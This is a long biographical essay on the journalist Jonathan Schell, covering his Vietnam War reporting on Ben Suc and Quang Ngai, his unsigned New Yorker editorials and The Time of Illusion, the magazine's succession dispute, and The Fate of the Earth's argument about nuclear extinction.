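# Jonathan Schell: Vietnam reporter, New Yorker writer and advocate of nuclear abolition

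## Education and reporting from Vietnam, 1943 to 1968

Jonathan Schell (1943–2014) was an American journalist and author. He became known for two reports on the American destruction of villages in South Vietnam, which The New Yorker printed and Knopf published as books in 1967 and 1968. He then wrote much of the magazine's political comment for two decades. His 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*, on nuclear war and human extinction, became an international bestseller, and he spent much of his later career arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

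### From New York to Saigon

Schell grew up in New York City, where he attended the Dalton School, and finished at the Putney School in Vermont. One of his classmates and closest friends was the future playwright Wallace Shawn, whose father, William Shawn, edited The New Yorker. In a 2024 essay for The New York Review of Books, Wallace Shawn recalled that the two boys read the magazine constantly, from long factual articles on the cultivation of oranges or the customs of Ugandan herdsmen to the work of James Baldwin and Hannah Arendt. Schell took to Zen Buddhism at fifteen. His older brother Orville, who became a well-known writer on China, steered him towards East Asian history. Orville had dropped out of college for a time and sailed to the Far East as a vegetable peeler on a Norwegian dynamite freighter. Schell told this story in his second book's dedication, which Thomas quotes in *Schell,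 Jonathan Edward*.

Schell majored in Far Eastern history at Harvard and wrote for the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*. He graduated magna cum laude in 1965, according to the publisher's biography in *The Military Half* (Penguin Random House, 2013), and went to Tokyo to learn Japanese at the International Christian University. He was not especially political. In an interview with the historian Chris Appy, which Tom Engelhardt reprinted in *In Memoriam*, Schell said he more or less believed the domino theory, that if one country fell to Communism its neighbours would follow. He could not see how the United States could leave Vietnam, or how it could win.

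While Schell was in Japan, the American force in Vietnam grew from fewer than 100,000 soldiers to more than 300,000. His round-the-world ticket home let him stop wherever he liked, and he decided to stop in Vietnam. On the plane he read the latest book by Bernard Fall, a leading authority on the war. In Saigon he telephoned François Sully, a French reporter for Newsweek whom he had met at Harvard, and took the book with him to the Newsweek office. Fall was at another desk there, asked to see the book and signed it. The two Frenchmen took an interest in Schell, who called himself an "ignorant graduate student", and persuaded the military to give him a press pass on the "somewhat deceptive basis" that he was reporting for the Crimson.

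The pass gave Schell free seats on helicopters and transport planes, and meals and a bed anywhere in the country. A day or two later, Fall and Sully called to say that something secret was about to happen and that a bus would leave at 4:30 a.m.

Several accounts, including Engelhardt's, date these events to 1966. But the operation Schell joined began on 8 January 1967, so he must have reached Saigon around the new year, aged twenty-three. He was still twenty-three when The New Yorker printed his article that July, but had turned twenty-four by the time the book came out in October, which probably explains the higher age given in some tributes.

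### The Village of Ben Suc

The bus led to Operation Cedar Falls, the largest American operation of the war to that date. Its target was the Iron Triangle, a patch of jungle north-west of Saigon that had long been a stronghold of the Vietcong, the Communist-led guerrillas fighting the South Vietnamese government. History News Network's *Bedtime Stories Governments Tell During Wartime* sets out the plan as The New York Times reported it that week. Troops would wreck the tunnels and trenches in the jungle, and bulldozers would clear a perimeter around it and broad avenues through it. The army would remove the peasants from four villages on its edge and raze the villages. Few guerrillas were likely to be there at the time, but the operation was meant to make the area useless to them afterwards.

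Ben Suc, about thirty miles from Saigon, was the largest of the four. The Vietcong had controlled it since late 1964. South Vietnamese and American forces had "pacified" the area many times without catching any guerrillas, because word always got out. The Americans therefore hid the plan even from their South Vietnamese allies, according to the publisher's summary (Penguin Random House, 2012).

Schell learned of Ben Suc at a press briefing, where a major with an easel listed the parts of the operation. One was a helicopter attack on the village. Schell asked what would happen to the village afterwards, and the major said the army would destroy it and move the people out, then bulldoze and bomb it. Schell decided to follow that part of the operation from beginning to end, which gave him a subject most of the other correspondents did not have. When the reporters chose places among the sixty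 helicopters, many clamoured for the first or second. Schell was delighted to get number forty-seven, and later called this a little act of cowardice.

The helicopters landed on 8 January. Announcements from the air forbade the villagers to leave while bombing, shelling and machine-gunning went on around them. Soldiers then rounded people up and interrogators tried to separate Vietcong from villagers, often under pressure, while army medics opened a hospital for casualties of the attack, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Village of Ben Suc* (1967). Nobody had a reliable way to tell Vietcong from villagers. Most of the people left in Ben Suc were women, children and the old, since many of the men were away fighting. Shawn's New York Review of Books essay puts the dead at perhaps twenty-five, maybe several more. The Times reported forty-one dead on the first day, including those in the surrounding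 area.

The soldiers then emptied the village. They soaked the grass roofs with petrol and lit them. Bulldozers crushed what was left, and aircraft bombed the rubble. In his last sentence Schell writes that the Americans, having decided to destroy the village, now wanted to wipe out "every possible indication" that it had existed.

About half the book takes place in the camp to which the army took the villagers. Penguin Random House's *The Village of Ben Suc* records that American planners had intended to move them to model settlements called "New Life Villages". Instead, the villagers got a makeshift compound with three meals a day, a film at night, a few hours of propaganda and nothing to do. Shawn thinks this half matters more, and he has a good case. The army was very competent at removing a village. It then had to persuade people whose homes it had burned, and some of whose relatives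 it had killed, to support the government it was defending. At this the soldiers behaved like bored staff in a badly run office, doing the minimum and telling one another that it was going well. Schell drew the conclusion himself only much later, when he told Appy in an interview that the more the Americans won on the battlefield, the more they lost politically.

### Description without comment

Schell hardly ever argues in the book. John Dillon of The Christian Science Monitor said at the time that Schell "lets the events speak", and one scene from the first day shows how much he had to arrange them to do this. Mark Danner quotes the scene in full in *In Memoriam*.

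Schell is sitting with some soldiers by a road on the edge of Ben Suc when a man pedals fast towards them on a bicycle from the direction of the village. Schell notes that the man is wearing a black, collarless, pyjama-like garment, which is both the ordinary dress of Vietnamese peasants and the uniform of the National Liberation Front, the Vietcong's formal name. He also notes that the man is disobeying the voices from the helicopters, but has apparently already ridden past a long line of American soldiers without being stopped. About twenty yards further on, a machine gun fires from a copse in front of the man. A second burst follows immediately from a vegetable field, and he flies off the bicycle into a ditch.

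The soldier who fired from the field, whom Schell identifies only by his Minolta camera, walks over with an engineer. The engineer feels the man's wrist and says he is dead. They stand looking down at him with folded arms, and Schell compares them to people "giving him a chance" to speak. The engineer then declares that the man was a Vietcong, explaining that he was dressed like one and was leaving town.

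Schell does not answer him and does not need to, because the reader learned a few lines earlier that every peasant dresses this way. Schell describes the clothes, then the shots, and then the engineer's reason, when the man is already dead and the reader knows the evidence is worthless. Next, the soldier with the camera says he saw the cyclist and asked himself, "Do I shoot?" He says somebody in the bushes then fired, so he fired too. The man in the bushes never appears. Finally the engineer, who has never seen a dead person before, says he doesn't feel bad, repeats it, and talks himself into being glad.

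Danner calls this description "wholly uninflected" and compares it with what the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky called estrangement, in which the writer reports a familiar thing so blankly that the reader sees it as if for the first time. He also concludes that the scene shows a murder. Both judgements go a little too far. Schell does colour the passage. The soldiers gaze off "in a puzzled way", the engineer speaks with "a hard edge of defiance", and Schell uses a simile for the folded arms. The scene also doesn't establish whether the cyclist was a guerrilla. It shows that the two men standing over him did not know, and that one of them had killed him, or helped to, only because someone else was shooting.

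The newspapers were much surer. In the first reports in the Times, on 11 January, as History News Network recounts, there was "little question" that the men fleeing on bicycles and through the rice paddies were Vietcong. The same reports described a village that was ill-kept and tattered, with widespread chronic illness, whose 3,800 residents would get new land and tin-roofed houses better than their own. Schell gave the population as about 3,500 and called the village prosperous until a few months before, with a recorded history going back to the late eighteenth century. If it looked tattered, American bombs had made it so. He quoted an American medic on how healthy the villagers were. The tin-roofed houses did not yet exist. (The figure of 6,000 that turns up in some accounts is the number of people in the camp, who came from the whole cleared area.)

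The comparison is not entirely fair to the Times, whose reporters had daily deadlines and a whole war to cover, while Schell had no deadline and, at that point, no commission. When the paper's Tom Buckley reached the camp on 15 January, he described canvas-topped sheds on a wasteland and people trying to piece together "suddenly shattered lives". Yet the day before, the Times had carried his favourable profile of a South Vietnamese major as an honest, efficient new type of official. Schell's explanation was that both reporters and officers had brought a story with them to Vietnam and fitted what they saw into it. The press counted the Vietcong dead and captured, perhaps accurately, but left out that the army was throwing people off their land.

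Shawn writes that it was natural for Schell to offer the piece to The New Yorker. William Shawn gave it almost the whole issue of 15 July 1967, which Engelhardt recalled the magazine had not done since John Hersey's *Hiroshima* in 1946. Knopf published the book on 16 October. In The New York Times Book Review, John Mecklin called it "written with a skill that many a veteran war reporter will envy". Most Americans still saw their army in the light of the Second World War, and according to Shawn, some readers never forgave Schell.

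### The Military Half

By then Schell had already returned to Vietnam for The New Yorker, in the summer of 1967. He began by following the press corps, which was covering South Vietnam's election. One day the reporters went to a village for a campaign rally, but no candidates came. The only other person there was an old man with a bullhorn announcing that a rally would take place. Schell took the next helicopter out and looked for another subject.

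Schell reported on the bombing of South Vietnam. Reporters had written a good deal about the air campaign against the North, but American aircraft were doing far more damage in the South, the country the United States was defending. Schell later recalled in *Jonathan Schell, Seeing the Reality of the Vietnam War, 50 Years Late* that he reached I Corps, South Vietnam's northernmost military region, early in August. Day after day he flew over two of its provinces, Quang Ngai and Quang Tin, in the back seat of the small Cessnas of the forward air controllers, who picked targets and directed bombers to them. The planes twisted constantly to avoid ground fire, and the heat and motion made him sick. Through earphones he heard the controller, the bomber pilots and the troops on the ground talking to one another. He told Appy that he wrote it all down "as if it were a lecture at Harvard".

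In a typical strike, troops on the ground radioed a request, and the controller found the location, marked it with a phosphorus rocket and directed the bombers to it. The marking rocket could blow up a house, and burning phosphorus is very hard to put out on skin. Deciding what counted as an enemy target was difficult. Kirkus Reviews (1968) highlighted the answers Schell got when he asked pilots how they told civilians from guerrillas. One said it was a "feel", and another said that anyone who ran was Vietcong. Pilots attacked huts and churches, some flying white flags, as enemy structures.

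Before a raid, leaflets warned villagers that if the Vietcong used their village they could "expect death from the sky". Leaflets after the raid told them that they had been bombed for harbouring Vietcong and would be bombed again if they continued. The army had moved people out before earlier operations, but it ordered no evacuation for the one Schell watched. He saw long lines of houses catch fire one after another as the troops advanced.

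Schell also reported from the ground. He visited a refugee camp, talked to peasants just out of their villages, and interviewed an American aid adviser, a Vietnamese province chief and officers in charge of propaganda. He drank with the pilots, who sang him songs about dropping napalm on the town square and catching people at their morning prayers. Schell liked them and heard something like confession in the songs. He blamed the men who gave the orders more than the pilots, but he did not excuse himself either, saying, "I mean I didn't push the button, but I was there."

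People remember the book for its estimate that about 70 per cent of the villages in Quang Ngai had been destroyed. In Democracy Now!'s *Vietnam War Architect Robert McNamara Dies at 93*, Schell explained that he flew with maps in his lap, shaded in the ruined areas, estimated the proportion and checked his estimates with the pilots. He covered all of Quang Ngai and half of Quang Tin. Neil Sheehan's *Should We Have War Crimes Trials?* (1971) gives the base for the percentage as 450 hamlets, which would mean roughly 315 were destroyed. Shading a map by eye from a moving plane is a rough technique, and a reader might reasonably want some check on it.

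### The Pentagon's check

After Schell returned from Vietnam, Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT and a friend of his parents, arranged for him to see Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. Schell dated the meeting to the summer of 1967 in one account and to the autumn in another. The autumn seems likelier, since he also wrote that he left Vietnam five months before March 1968. McNamara took him to a map and asked him to point out the damage, which Schell could do in detail. McNamara then asked whether he had anything in writing, and Schell said he had a longhand version. McNamara lent him the office of an absent general, where Schell spent three days dictating an entire book into the general's Dictaphone while Pentagon typists produced clean copy. McNamara thanked him and never mentioned the book again.

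In 1982 Sheehan, while researching his history of the war, found official papers about the manuscript and brought Schell copies. Schell described them in *Remembering Robert McNamara*, published in The Nation. McNamara had sent the text to Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, who had an official retrace Schell's steps and requested a report. Officials interviewed the pilots again and took affidavits, and two civilian pilots flew over the province to check the damage figures. Officials also discussed publishing a rebuttal and getting The Atlantic, which Bunker wrongly thought was the publisher, to hold the article back. The report found that "Mr. Schell's estimates are substantially correct", and the matter seems to have ended there.

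This comes from Schell's summary of the papers. He wrote in The Nation that the report was meant to discredit him, but said on Democracy Now! that he couldn't be sure. The finding is hard to dismiss, since the people who made it had every reason to want the opposite. The report's author also complained that Schell had not appreciated that the population was "totally hostile". Schell thought this complaint summed up the whole error of the war, because the best reason for not fighting it had become an excuse for how the Americans fought it.

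*The Military Half* came out on 17 June 1968. In the preface Schell wrote that "all of us must share the responsibility for this war", and hoped that a record of what he had seen would help Americans understand what they were doing. Jonathan Mirsky, reviewing it in The Nation, knew "no book which has made me angrier and more ashamed". Three years later Sheehan listed it among the works that he thought raised the question of whether American leaders had committed war crimes. Sheehan had been in Quang Ngai in November 1965 and found five fishing hamlets wrecked by naval guns and aircraft. Local officials counted at least 184 civilians dead, and Sheehan's own count was perhaps 600. It had not occurred to him then that this might be a crime. Schell said that he too, at twenty-three, had no notion of what a war crime was.

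### What he had missed

In 1988 Engelhardt, by then an editor at Pantheon, reissued the two reports in one volume as *The Real War*, with a new essay by Schell. Schell gave his fullest judgement of the reports in 2013, when he reviewed *Kill Anything That Moves*, a history of American atrocities in Vietnam by the journalist Nick Turse.

Schell wrote that he could see and measure the results of the campaign in I Corps from the air, but had not been able to watch most of the important operations on the ground. The soldiers he tried to interview would not talk. One said only that Schell wouldn't believe it, and that after the war nobody would ever know. Schell wrote that he had seen "mainly one aspect of one corner of the war", too little for any general statement about how Americans were fighting it. In March 1968, about five months after he left, American soldiers murdered more than 500 civilians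 at My Lai, in the same province of Quang Ngai. The public learned of the massacre only in 1969, through a soldier, Ron Ridenhour, and the reporter Seymour Hersh. *The Military Half*, published between the massacre and its disclosure, does not mention it.

Turse had worked through court-martial records, Pentagon files and interviews in both countries, and Schell accepted his conclusion that killings of this kind were the norm. Schell now thought My Lai was exceptional "only in the numbers killed". He acknowledged that Turse could not quantify the overall picture. Turse's conclusion rests on many similar cases from different units and places, and on a few operations for which figures exist. In one, in the Mekong Delta, the army's reported ratio of enemy to American dead rose from 24:1 to 134:1, and Schell believed most of the supposed enemy dead were civilians.

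He also tried to explain how it had happened. In his account, Washington had sent the troops to rescue a population that mostly wanted them gone. No one had told the troops what to do about that, so they improvised, often savagely and not always in the same way from one village to the next. Commanders then turned some of the improvisation into policy by rewarding high body counts. He found both of the usual explanations, rogue units and orders from the top, inadequate. Schell wrote that presidents believed whoever lost Vietnam would lose the next election, and that while they believed it, no news from Vietnam could change the policy. His own reporting had reached the secretary of defence in 1967, and the government had checked it and found it correct.

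## Two decades at The New Yorker under William Shawn, 1967 to 1987

Schell enrolled at Harvard in 1967 as a graduate student in Far Eastern history, but The New Yorker made him a staff writer that year, and he stayed at the magazine for two decades. Much of his work there was unsigned. According to *Schell, Jonathan Edward*, he contributed from January 1969 to Notes and Comment, the unsigned essay that opened each issue and served as the magazine's editorial. He became the main writer of Notes and Comment.

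### Notes and Comment

Comment was mostly solemn by Schell's time, but it had not always been. E. B. White, who wrote many of the earlier Comments, said in one in 1945 that he felt like a man who had set out for a Punch-and-Judy show and wandered into *Hamlet* by mistake, as James Wolcott recalls in *The Love Bug* (1998).

Two colleagues described in 1998 memoirs how Schell and William Shawn produced Comment. Lillian Ross, a staff writer and Shawn's companion for forty years, recalled that the two men talked at length about the subject, Schell wrote a draft, and they revised and finished it together. They did this week after week for about twenty years. Ved Mehta, another staff writer, remembered that Shawn spent an hour or more in Schell's office most afternoons, which he seemed to do for nobody else. Mehta thought this was because Comment was the closest thing the magazine had to an editorial,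 so it had to match Shawn's own judgement. Hilton Kramer, editor of the conservative monthly The New Criterion, quotes both passages in the Washington Examiner's *Mr. Shawn, He Dead*, a review that ridicules everyone involved.

The Comments were therefore not quite Schell's alone, although he later collected them under his own name. Readers knew none of this. Mark Danner, who went on to write for the magazine, was a teenager in Utica, New York, when he found Schell's Comment on Nixon's 1969 "silent majority" speech in the public library. Nixon used the phrase for Americans who, he said, supported him on the war and did not demonstrate. The Comment attacked his administration's treatment of demonstrators. Danner thought it sounded like the voice of God, and it didn't occur to him that a single person had written it. He later said Schell's equipment was the newspaper, the Constitution and his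 own two eyes.

In the early Comments Schell kept asking what the war was for. Officials warned that South Vietnam would fall within a month of an American withdrawal. He replied that a government without popular support, and held up only by Americans, had already fallen. In June 1971 he wrote about the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the war, which had just reached the press.

By April 1972 Nixon had brought most of the ground troops home and was relying on air power. Schell had seen the same kind of bombing from the back seat of a Cessna five years earlier. In the Comment of 22 April he wrote that no nation had ever unleashed "so much violence with so little risk to itself", and that this way of fighting involved everyone in "killing in a cause we are no longer willing to die for". Critics of the war usually objected that it was killing Americans, but Schell argued that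 because it now killed so few of them, the government could fight without its people's support.

In 1972 Schell also took leave from the magazine to write speeches for George McGovern, the Democrat who ran against Nixon on a promise to end the war. Kramer, who found this in Mehta's memoir, took it to show that the magazine's politics were simply McGovern's. Working for a candidate does make an editorial writer less independent, but the Comment writer's preference must already have been clear to most readers that year.

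Wolcott says that the editorials on Vietnam and Watergate lost the magazine advertising but made it "the flagship of mainstream dissent". Schell received a national award in literature in 1973. He kept writing editorials after Nixon resigned, including one in August 1978 about the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of a neo-Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois. Notes and Comment won the George Polk Award for commentary in 1979. The Paris Review's *Jonathan Schell* credits him with a "moral but never preachy tone", though some of his colleagues would have disagreed.

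In 1989 Pantheon published Schell's Comments from 1969 to 1975 as *Observing the Nixon Years*. Shawn wrote in the preface that he was struck most by the unexpectedness of Schell's thought: "He is constantly saying what has not been said before."

### The Time of Illusion

Schell had already turned the same material into a connected argument in *The Time of Illusion*, which ran in The New Yorker before Knopf published it in 1976. Most readers had lived through the events it covers, but few could see how they fitted together. These events included the invasion of Cambodia, the attacks on demonstrators and the press, the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices and Nixon's resignation in 1974.

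A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in June 1976 explained why nobody could have written the book earlier. While Nixon governed, the public had only the White House's statements, press coverage that largely followed them, and the events themselves. The private memos and covert operations came out only as the administration collapsed. Schell put all of this into one chronology, so that readers could compare what officials said with what they were secretly doing. For example, the reviewer noted, the administration withdrew ground troops while secretly bombing Cambodia, and it mined Haiphong harbour against Soviet ships while secretly arranging grain deals with the Soviet Union.

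Schell's explanation begins with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Under the policy of "massive retaliation", the United States answered threats to its interests by going to the brink of nuclear war and hoping the other side would back down. Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, and General Maxwell Taylor both saw that the Soviet leaders had little reason to believe the United States would start a nuclear war over a small encroachment far away, since the war would destroy the United States as well. But if the country refused to run any risk, Kissinger wrote in 1957, it would be giving the Soviet rulers "a blank check".

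Kissinger and Taylor proposed limited war, fought below the nuclear level in places where the two great powers did not confront each other directly. Such a war would let the United States resist Communism without blowing up the world. It would also show that the country was willing to fight, which Taylor thought would make the nuclear threat more believable.

Schell thought this second purpose ruined the first. A country could not prove its nuclear resolve by using the weapons, so it had to prove it in limited wars, the only kind left to fight. Each one therefore put the credibility of American power as a whole at stake. If the United States gave up in Vietnam, other countries might doubt its word everywhere. This reasoning made defeat unacceptable even in a limited war, which was supposed to be a war a country could lose without grave harm. In a 2006 conversation with the journalism professor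 Robert Boynton, published as Schell and Boynton (2007), *People's power vs. nuclear power*, Schell said policymakers felt they had to persist however heavy the war's toll became, and however worthless its objectives on the ground.

It was also hard to say when such a war had been won. An army can see whether it holds a hill, but it cannot see whether it has secured credibility, which consists of other people's beliefs about what a government would do in some unspecified future crisis. No amount of bombing could settle those beliefs, so there was always a case for a little more. In the early 1970s Schell had described credibility as "the image of the truth", which American governments had come to prefer to candour.

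The last part of Schell's argument concerns the war's effect on politics at home. Presidents found it difficult to tell citizens that their sons were dying to make the country look determined, so they concealed and evaded. Worse, if the aim was to look determined, a large protest in Washington damaged the war effort directly, perhaps more than a defeat in the field. Nixon's White House came to treat critics as enemies. It drew up a list of them, tapped telephones and built a secret investigative staff, steps that led toward Watergate.

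Schell found the same habit of mind in ordinary domestic business. Kirkus Reviews highlighted his account of how the White House courted defeats in Congress when they suited its political "scenarios". Schell wrote that Nixon "manufactured events and then he 'responded' to them". Earlier presidents had lied about what they were doing, but in Schell's view Nixon's staff had begun deciding what to do by asking how it would look.

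### How well the argument holds

The evidence is good for Vietnam, because officials had said much of it themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a 1962 memo that what mattered was the "psychological impact" a firm American position would have on other countries. Johnson said in 1965 that withdrawal would shake confidence in America's word, and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said in 1967 that the country was fighting because it had promised to. Politicians like to give noble reasons in public, so the speeches are weaker evidence than the memo, but it would be strange for Rusk to cite a promise if he had a better reason for the war.

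Schell called Vietnam "a theorists' war par excellence". Liberals tended to describe it instead as a quagmire into which the United States had stumbled, and much of the left saw it as a racist and imperialist war. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed with Schell rather than with either group. The reviewer thought the strategists had reasoned carefully but tested their theory in the wrong place, because they mistook a local conflict for a move by World Communism.

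The link to Watergate is weaker. The same reviewer pointed out that Johnson believed in credibility as firmly as Nixon did, yet left office without trying to wreck the Constitution. The doctrine therefore can't fully explain Watergate, and the reviewer concluded that character still matters. Schell's chronology gives his argument some support, since the wiretaps began in May 1969, while Nixon was hiding the bombing of Cambodia and three years before the break-in. This timing ties the abuses to the war but doesn't show that the theory of limited war caused them.

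Other writers on Watergate offered no such theory. J. Anthony Lukas's *Nightmare* also traced the abuses to 1969, but blamed the fear of losing and the resentments of the men around Nixon. In Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein's *The Final Days*, one of Nixon's lawyers concludes that there was "no grand strategy, just consistently bad judgment". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took that, plus some bad luck, to be the thesis of the whole book. This explanation is less interesting than Schell's, but it may well be right for some of the individual crimes.

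In his 2013 review of Turse's book, Schell gave more weight to the presidents' fear of losing the next election. The presidents could have had both motives, and either would have kept the troops there, but the electoral explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a theory of nuclear strategy.

Reviewers at the time complained more about the prose than the thesis. Kirkus Reviews found *The Time of Illusion* "diffuse" and its constant doubling back in time exasperating, but called its argument "consistently and appallingly convincing". Random House quotes Christopher Lehmann-Haupt of The New York Times, who thought Schell had raised "a shabby political story to the level of tragedy". Schell closed the book by saying the questions nuclear weapons had raised were still unanswered, and he took them up directly in the articles that became *The Fate of the Earth*.

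### The heir

In 1977, the year he turned seventy, Shawn chose Schell, then in his early thirties, to succeed him as editor. The staff objected at once, and Shawn dropped the plan. He revived it in 1982, but the staff revolted again and he withdrew Schell's name.

The obvious objection was that Schell had hardly edited anything. Kramer wrote that his qualifications were a mystery to everyone at the magazine except Shawn, and that on a rare occasion when Schell edited another writer's manuscript, Shawn had to repair the damage. The manuscript was Mehta's, and Mehta complained that the cuts made its "deeper resonances" sound hollow. This is not very strong evidence, because Mehta seems to have disliked being cut by anybody. Wolcott points out that he also complained to Shawn when Gardner Botsford cut his work, and the writer Renata Adler, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books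 in 2003, said that most writers could have no better editor than Botsford.

Kramer also repeats a different worry from Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who wrote about science for the magazine. In 1976 Schell asked him to explain relativity. About three minutes in, Schell said cheerfully that he guessed physics couldn't really be explained to the layman. Bernstein had been explaining it to laymen in The New Yorker for years, and was alarmed to learn soon afterwards that Schell might become his editor. The story shows Schell's lack of curiosity about a large part of what the magazine published, but it is weaker evidence of whether he could judge a political argument, which is what Shawn valued in him.

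Shawn based his case for Schell on long acquaintance. He had tested Schell's judgement against his own every week through Comment, and he trusted Schell's moral seriousness. Kramer said, less kindly, that Shawn wanted a successor who would keep up the magazine's political mission. As an illustration, he tells how the British journalist Henry Fairlie offered Shawn a profile of the United States Marine Corps, and Shawn walked him to the lift and explained that "here at the New Yorker we are opposed to war."

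Others besides conservatives found this tiresome. Adler, who loved Shawn, wrote that the magazine had developed "a moral certitude, an absence of self-doubt", especially about politics, and that this helped to destroy it. The magazine also published fiction, criticism, humour and cartoons, and it needed an editor who could look after all of them. The available evidence suggests the staff had good reason to doubt that Schell could do this, whatever they thought of his essays.

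They had other motives too. Mehta describes an attempted "coup" in which Botsford, Robert Bingham and Roger Angell, three of the most senior editors, nearly took control of the succession. Botsford's mother had once been married to Raoul Fleischmann, whose family published The New Yorker, which made some colleagues suspicious of him. Shawn's intentions are just as hard to judge. Adler believed that he "never had the slightest intention" of making way for anyone and used the talk of successors to keep his job. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found her view persuasive in 2000. If she was right, Schell spent years at the centre of a fight over a job that Shawn did not intend to give up.

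### The end of Shawn's New Yorker

In 1985 the Newhouse family's company, Advance Publications, which already owned about 17 per cent of the magazine, bought the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Legendary Editor Leaving New Yorker* gives the price as $142 million. According to The Awl's *The Letter*, Shawn told the staff that nobody had asked for their consent to the sale and that they had not given it. Under the merger agreement, Advance was to consult a group of staff members before choosing a new editor, but no such group ever met. By then Shawn favoured his deputy, Charles McGrath, as his successor. The business was in poor shape, with fewer advertising pages in 1985 than in any year since 1945.

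Schell was also writing about Ronald Reagan's America. *History in Sherman Park*, which the magazine ran in two parts and Knopf published in 1987, follows a Milwaukee couple and their neighbours through the 1984 election between Reagan and Walter Mondale. Summaries on the magazine's contributor page, *Jonathan Schell*, describe a neighbourhood of former liberals and aspiring yuppies, and how the campaign interacted with people's private fears, ambitions and beliefs. In his Comments from the same years, Schell often wrote about Reagan's image and the budget deficit behind it. Several covered the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. In one, he compared the affair with McCarthyism and Vietnam, as a case in which breaking constitutional law to protect national security had harmed it instead.

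On 12 January 1987 S. I. Newhouse told Shawn, who was seventy-nine, that Robert Gottlieb would replace him. Gottlieb ran Knopf, which Newhouse also owned and which had published all of Schell's books. The next afternoon Shawn told the assembled staff that he had still meant to choose a successor from among them. A committee wrote to Gottlieb asking him to decline the job. It expressed "sadness and outrage" at the way Newhouse had imposed him, and argued that only a long-standing member of the staff could keep the magazine coherent and independent.

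That week, the Los Angeles Times' *New Yorker Staff Protests Editor's Hiring* reported that about 170 people had signed the letter, including Schell, J. D. Salinger and Janet Malcolm. The Awl, which later published the letter in full, counted 154, which is probably more accurate. Gottlieb replied in three sentences that he understood their feelings and would take the job.

Most of the signers considered the matter closed. Malcolm later called the letter "an empty gesture", meant to make Shawn feel better. But Mehta says Shawn believed that everyone who had signed it would go down in the lift and never come back. Schell and Bill McKibben, a younger staff writer, resigned in solidarity with Shawn. (*Schell, Jonathan Edward* says Schell wrote for the magazine until 1988, which is hard to reconcile with his resigning then.) Lillian Ross also left but returned after Gottlieb's time.

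Mark Singer, another staff writer, said at the time that "the conscience of the magazine" was leaving. Years later, McGrath rejected this as "the Shawn mythology". He said Shawn was bitter, felt betrayed and thought everybody should have quit, while Gottlieb was, in his own way, "a highly moral and ethical person". McGrath was not neutral, since he had not signed the letter and soon became Gottlieb's deputy. But the signers had objected to how Newhouse made the appointment and had never promised to resign over it, so it seems unfair to call staying a failure of conscience. Gottlieb fired no one, and Schell could have kept his job.

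## The Fate of the Earth, The Abolition and their reception, 1982 to 1984

In *The Time of Illusion* Schell had traced the Vietnam War to nuclear strategy and its need for credibility. In his published conversation with Boynton, he later gave a simpler account of how the war led him to the subject of nuclear weapons. He had grown up seeing American wealth used for ordinary things, such as taking children to school and stocking supermarkets. In Vietnam he saw the same wealth used for senseless destruction. He concluded that "a few bad decisions" could turn the world upside down, and that the government might be going just as wrong with its nuclear weapons.

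Schell had worried about nuclear weapons before. According to Associated Press' *Jonathan Schell, anti-war activist, dead at 70*, he remembered the headlines about the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953, and Henry Kissinger taught him at Harvard. When he read the strategists there, he felt that the bomb's supporters were "politically sane but morally crazy" and that its opponents were the reverse. Talk of fighting a limited nuclear war prompted him to write three long essays, which The New Yorker ran in February 1982 and Knopf published as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*, on 26 April.

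### From one bomb to the biosphere

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) counted some fifty thousand warheads in the world, with about 1.6 million times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American and Soviet leaders had both said that a nuclear war might finish mankind, but they used such phrases loosely. Schell asked separately how likely such a war was to destroy the warring countries, civilisation, the human species and all life on earth.

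The first essay, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", begins with a single bomb on New York, moves on to an attack on the whole United States, and ends with damage to the global environment. The title refers to what would be left of the country, since insects and grasses tolerate radiation far better than people do.

Schell took his science from the government's standard textbook on nuclear weapons, a 1979 study for Congress, a Japanese survey of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences and his own interviews with scientists. Damage to the ozone layer worried him most. The explosions would throw nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere and destroy part of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet might blind animals worldwide, scald crops and disable an unprotected person in ten minutes. He also expected about two degrees Fahrenheit of cooling,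 which could be enough to end wheat-growing in Canada. Global fallout looked moderate by comparison. The Academy expected fallout from a war that used half the world's explosive power to raise the death rate from cancer by 2 per cent.

Schell thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that blast and radiation would kill everybody directly. He feared that all these effects would combine in ways nobody could predict and make the earth unfit for people. He concluded that a full-scale nuclear war could lead to extinction, and acknowledged that this conclusion rested as much on scientists' ignorance as on their knowledge.

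Attention has since moved from ozone to soot. Studies later in the 1980s warned of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. Schell had allowed for only one degree of cooling from dust and smoke together. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) identifies major uncertainties at each stage from the explosions to their effects, and does not cover fallout. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. This later work supports Schell's view that the outcome is uncertain more than it supports his account of the mechanism.

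### The second death

Schell thought that extinction differed in kind, not just in degree, from a very bad nuclear war, and he imagined two catastrophes to show why. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million alive on a habitable earth, and they may one day restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone and does no other harm. Schell points out that nobody's life is shorter "by a single day", but the species dies out. He called this loss of all future generations the second death. A nuclear war that ended the species would also kill everyone alive, and he feared that people would be too overwhelmed by those deaths to notice the loss of future generations.

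It is hard to say who suffers the second loss, because the victims never exist. Schell acknowledged this difficulty when he asked against whom such a crime would be committed. His best answer drew on Hannah Arendt's idea of the "common world", meaning the institutions, cities, art and science that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. The common world survives the death of any one person, but extinction would end it, together with everything that earlier generations had put into it. Schell accepted that saving future people would also expose them to every kind of suffering, and he thought the living should accept this, much as parents do.

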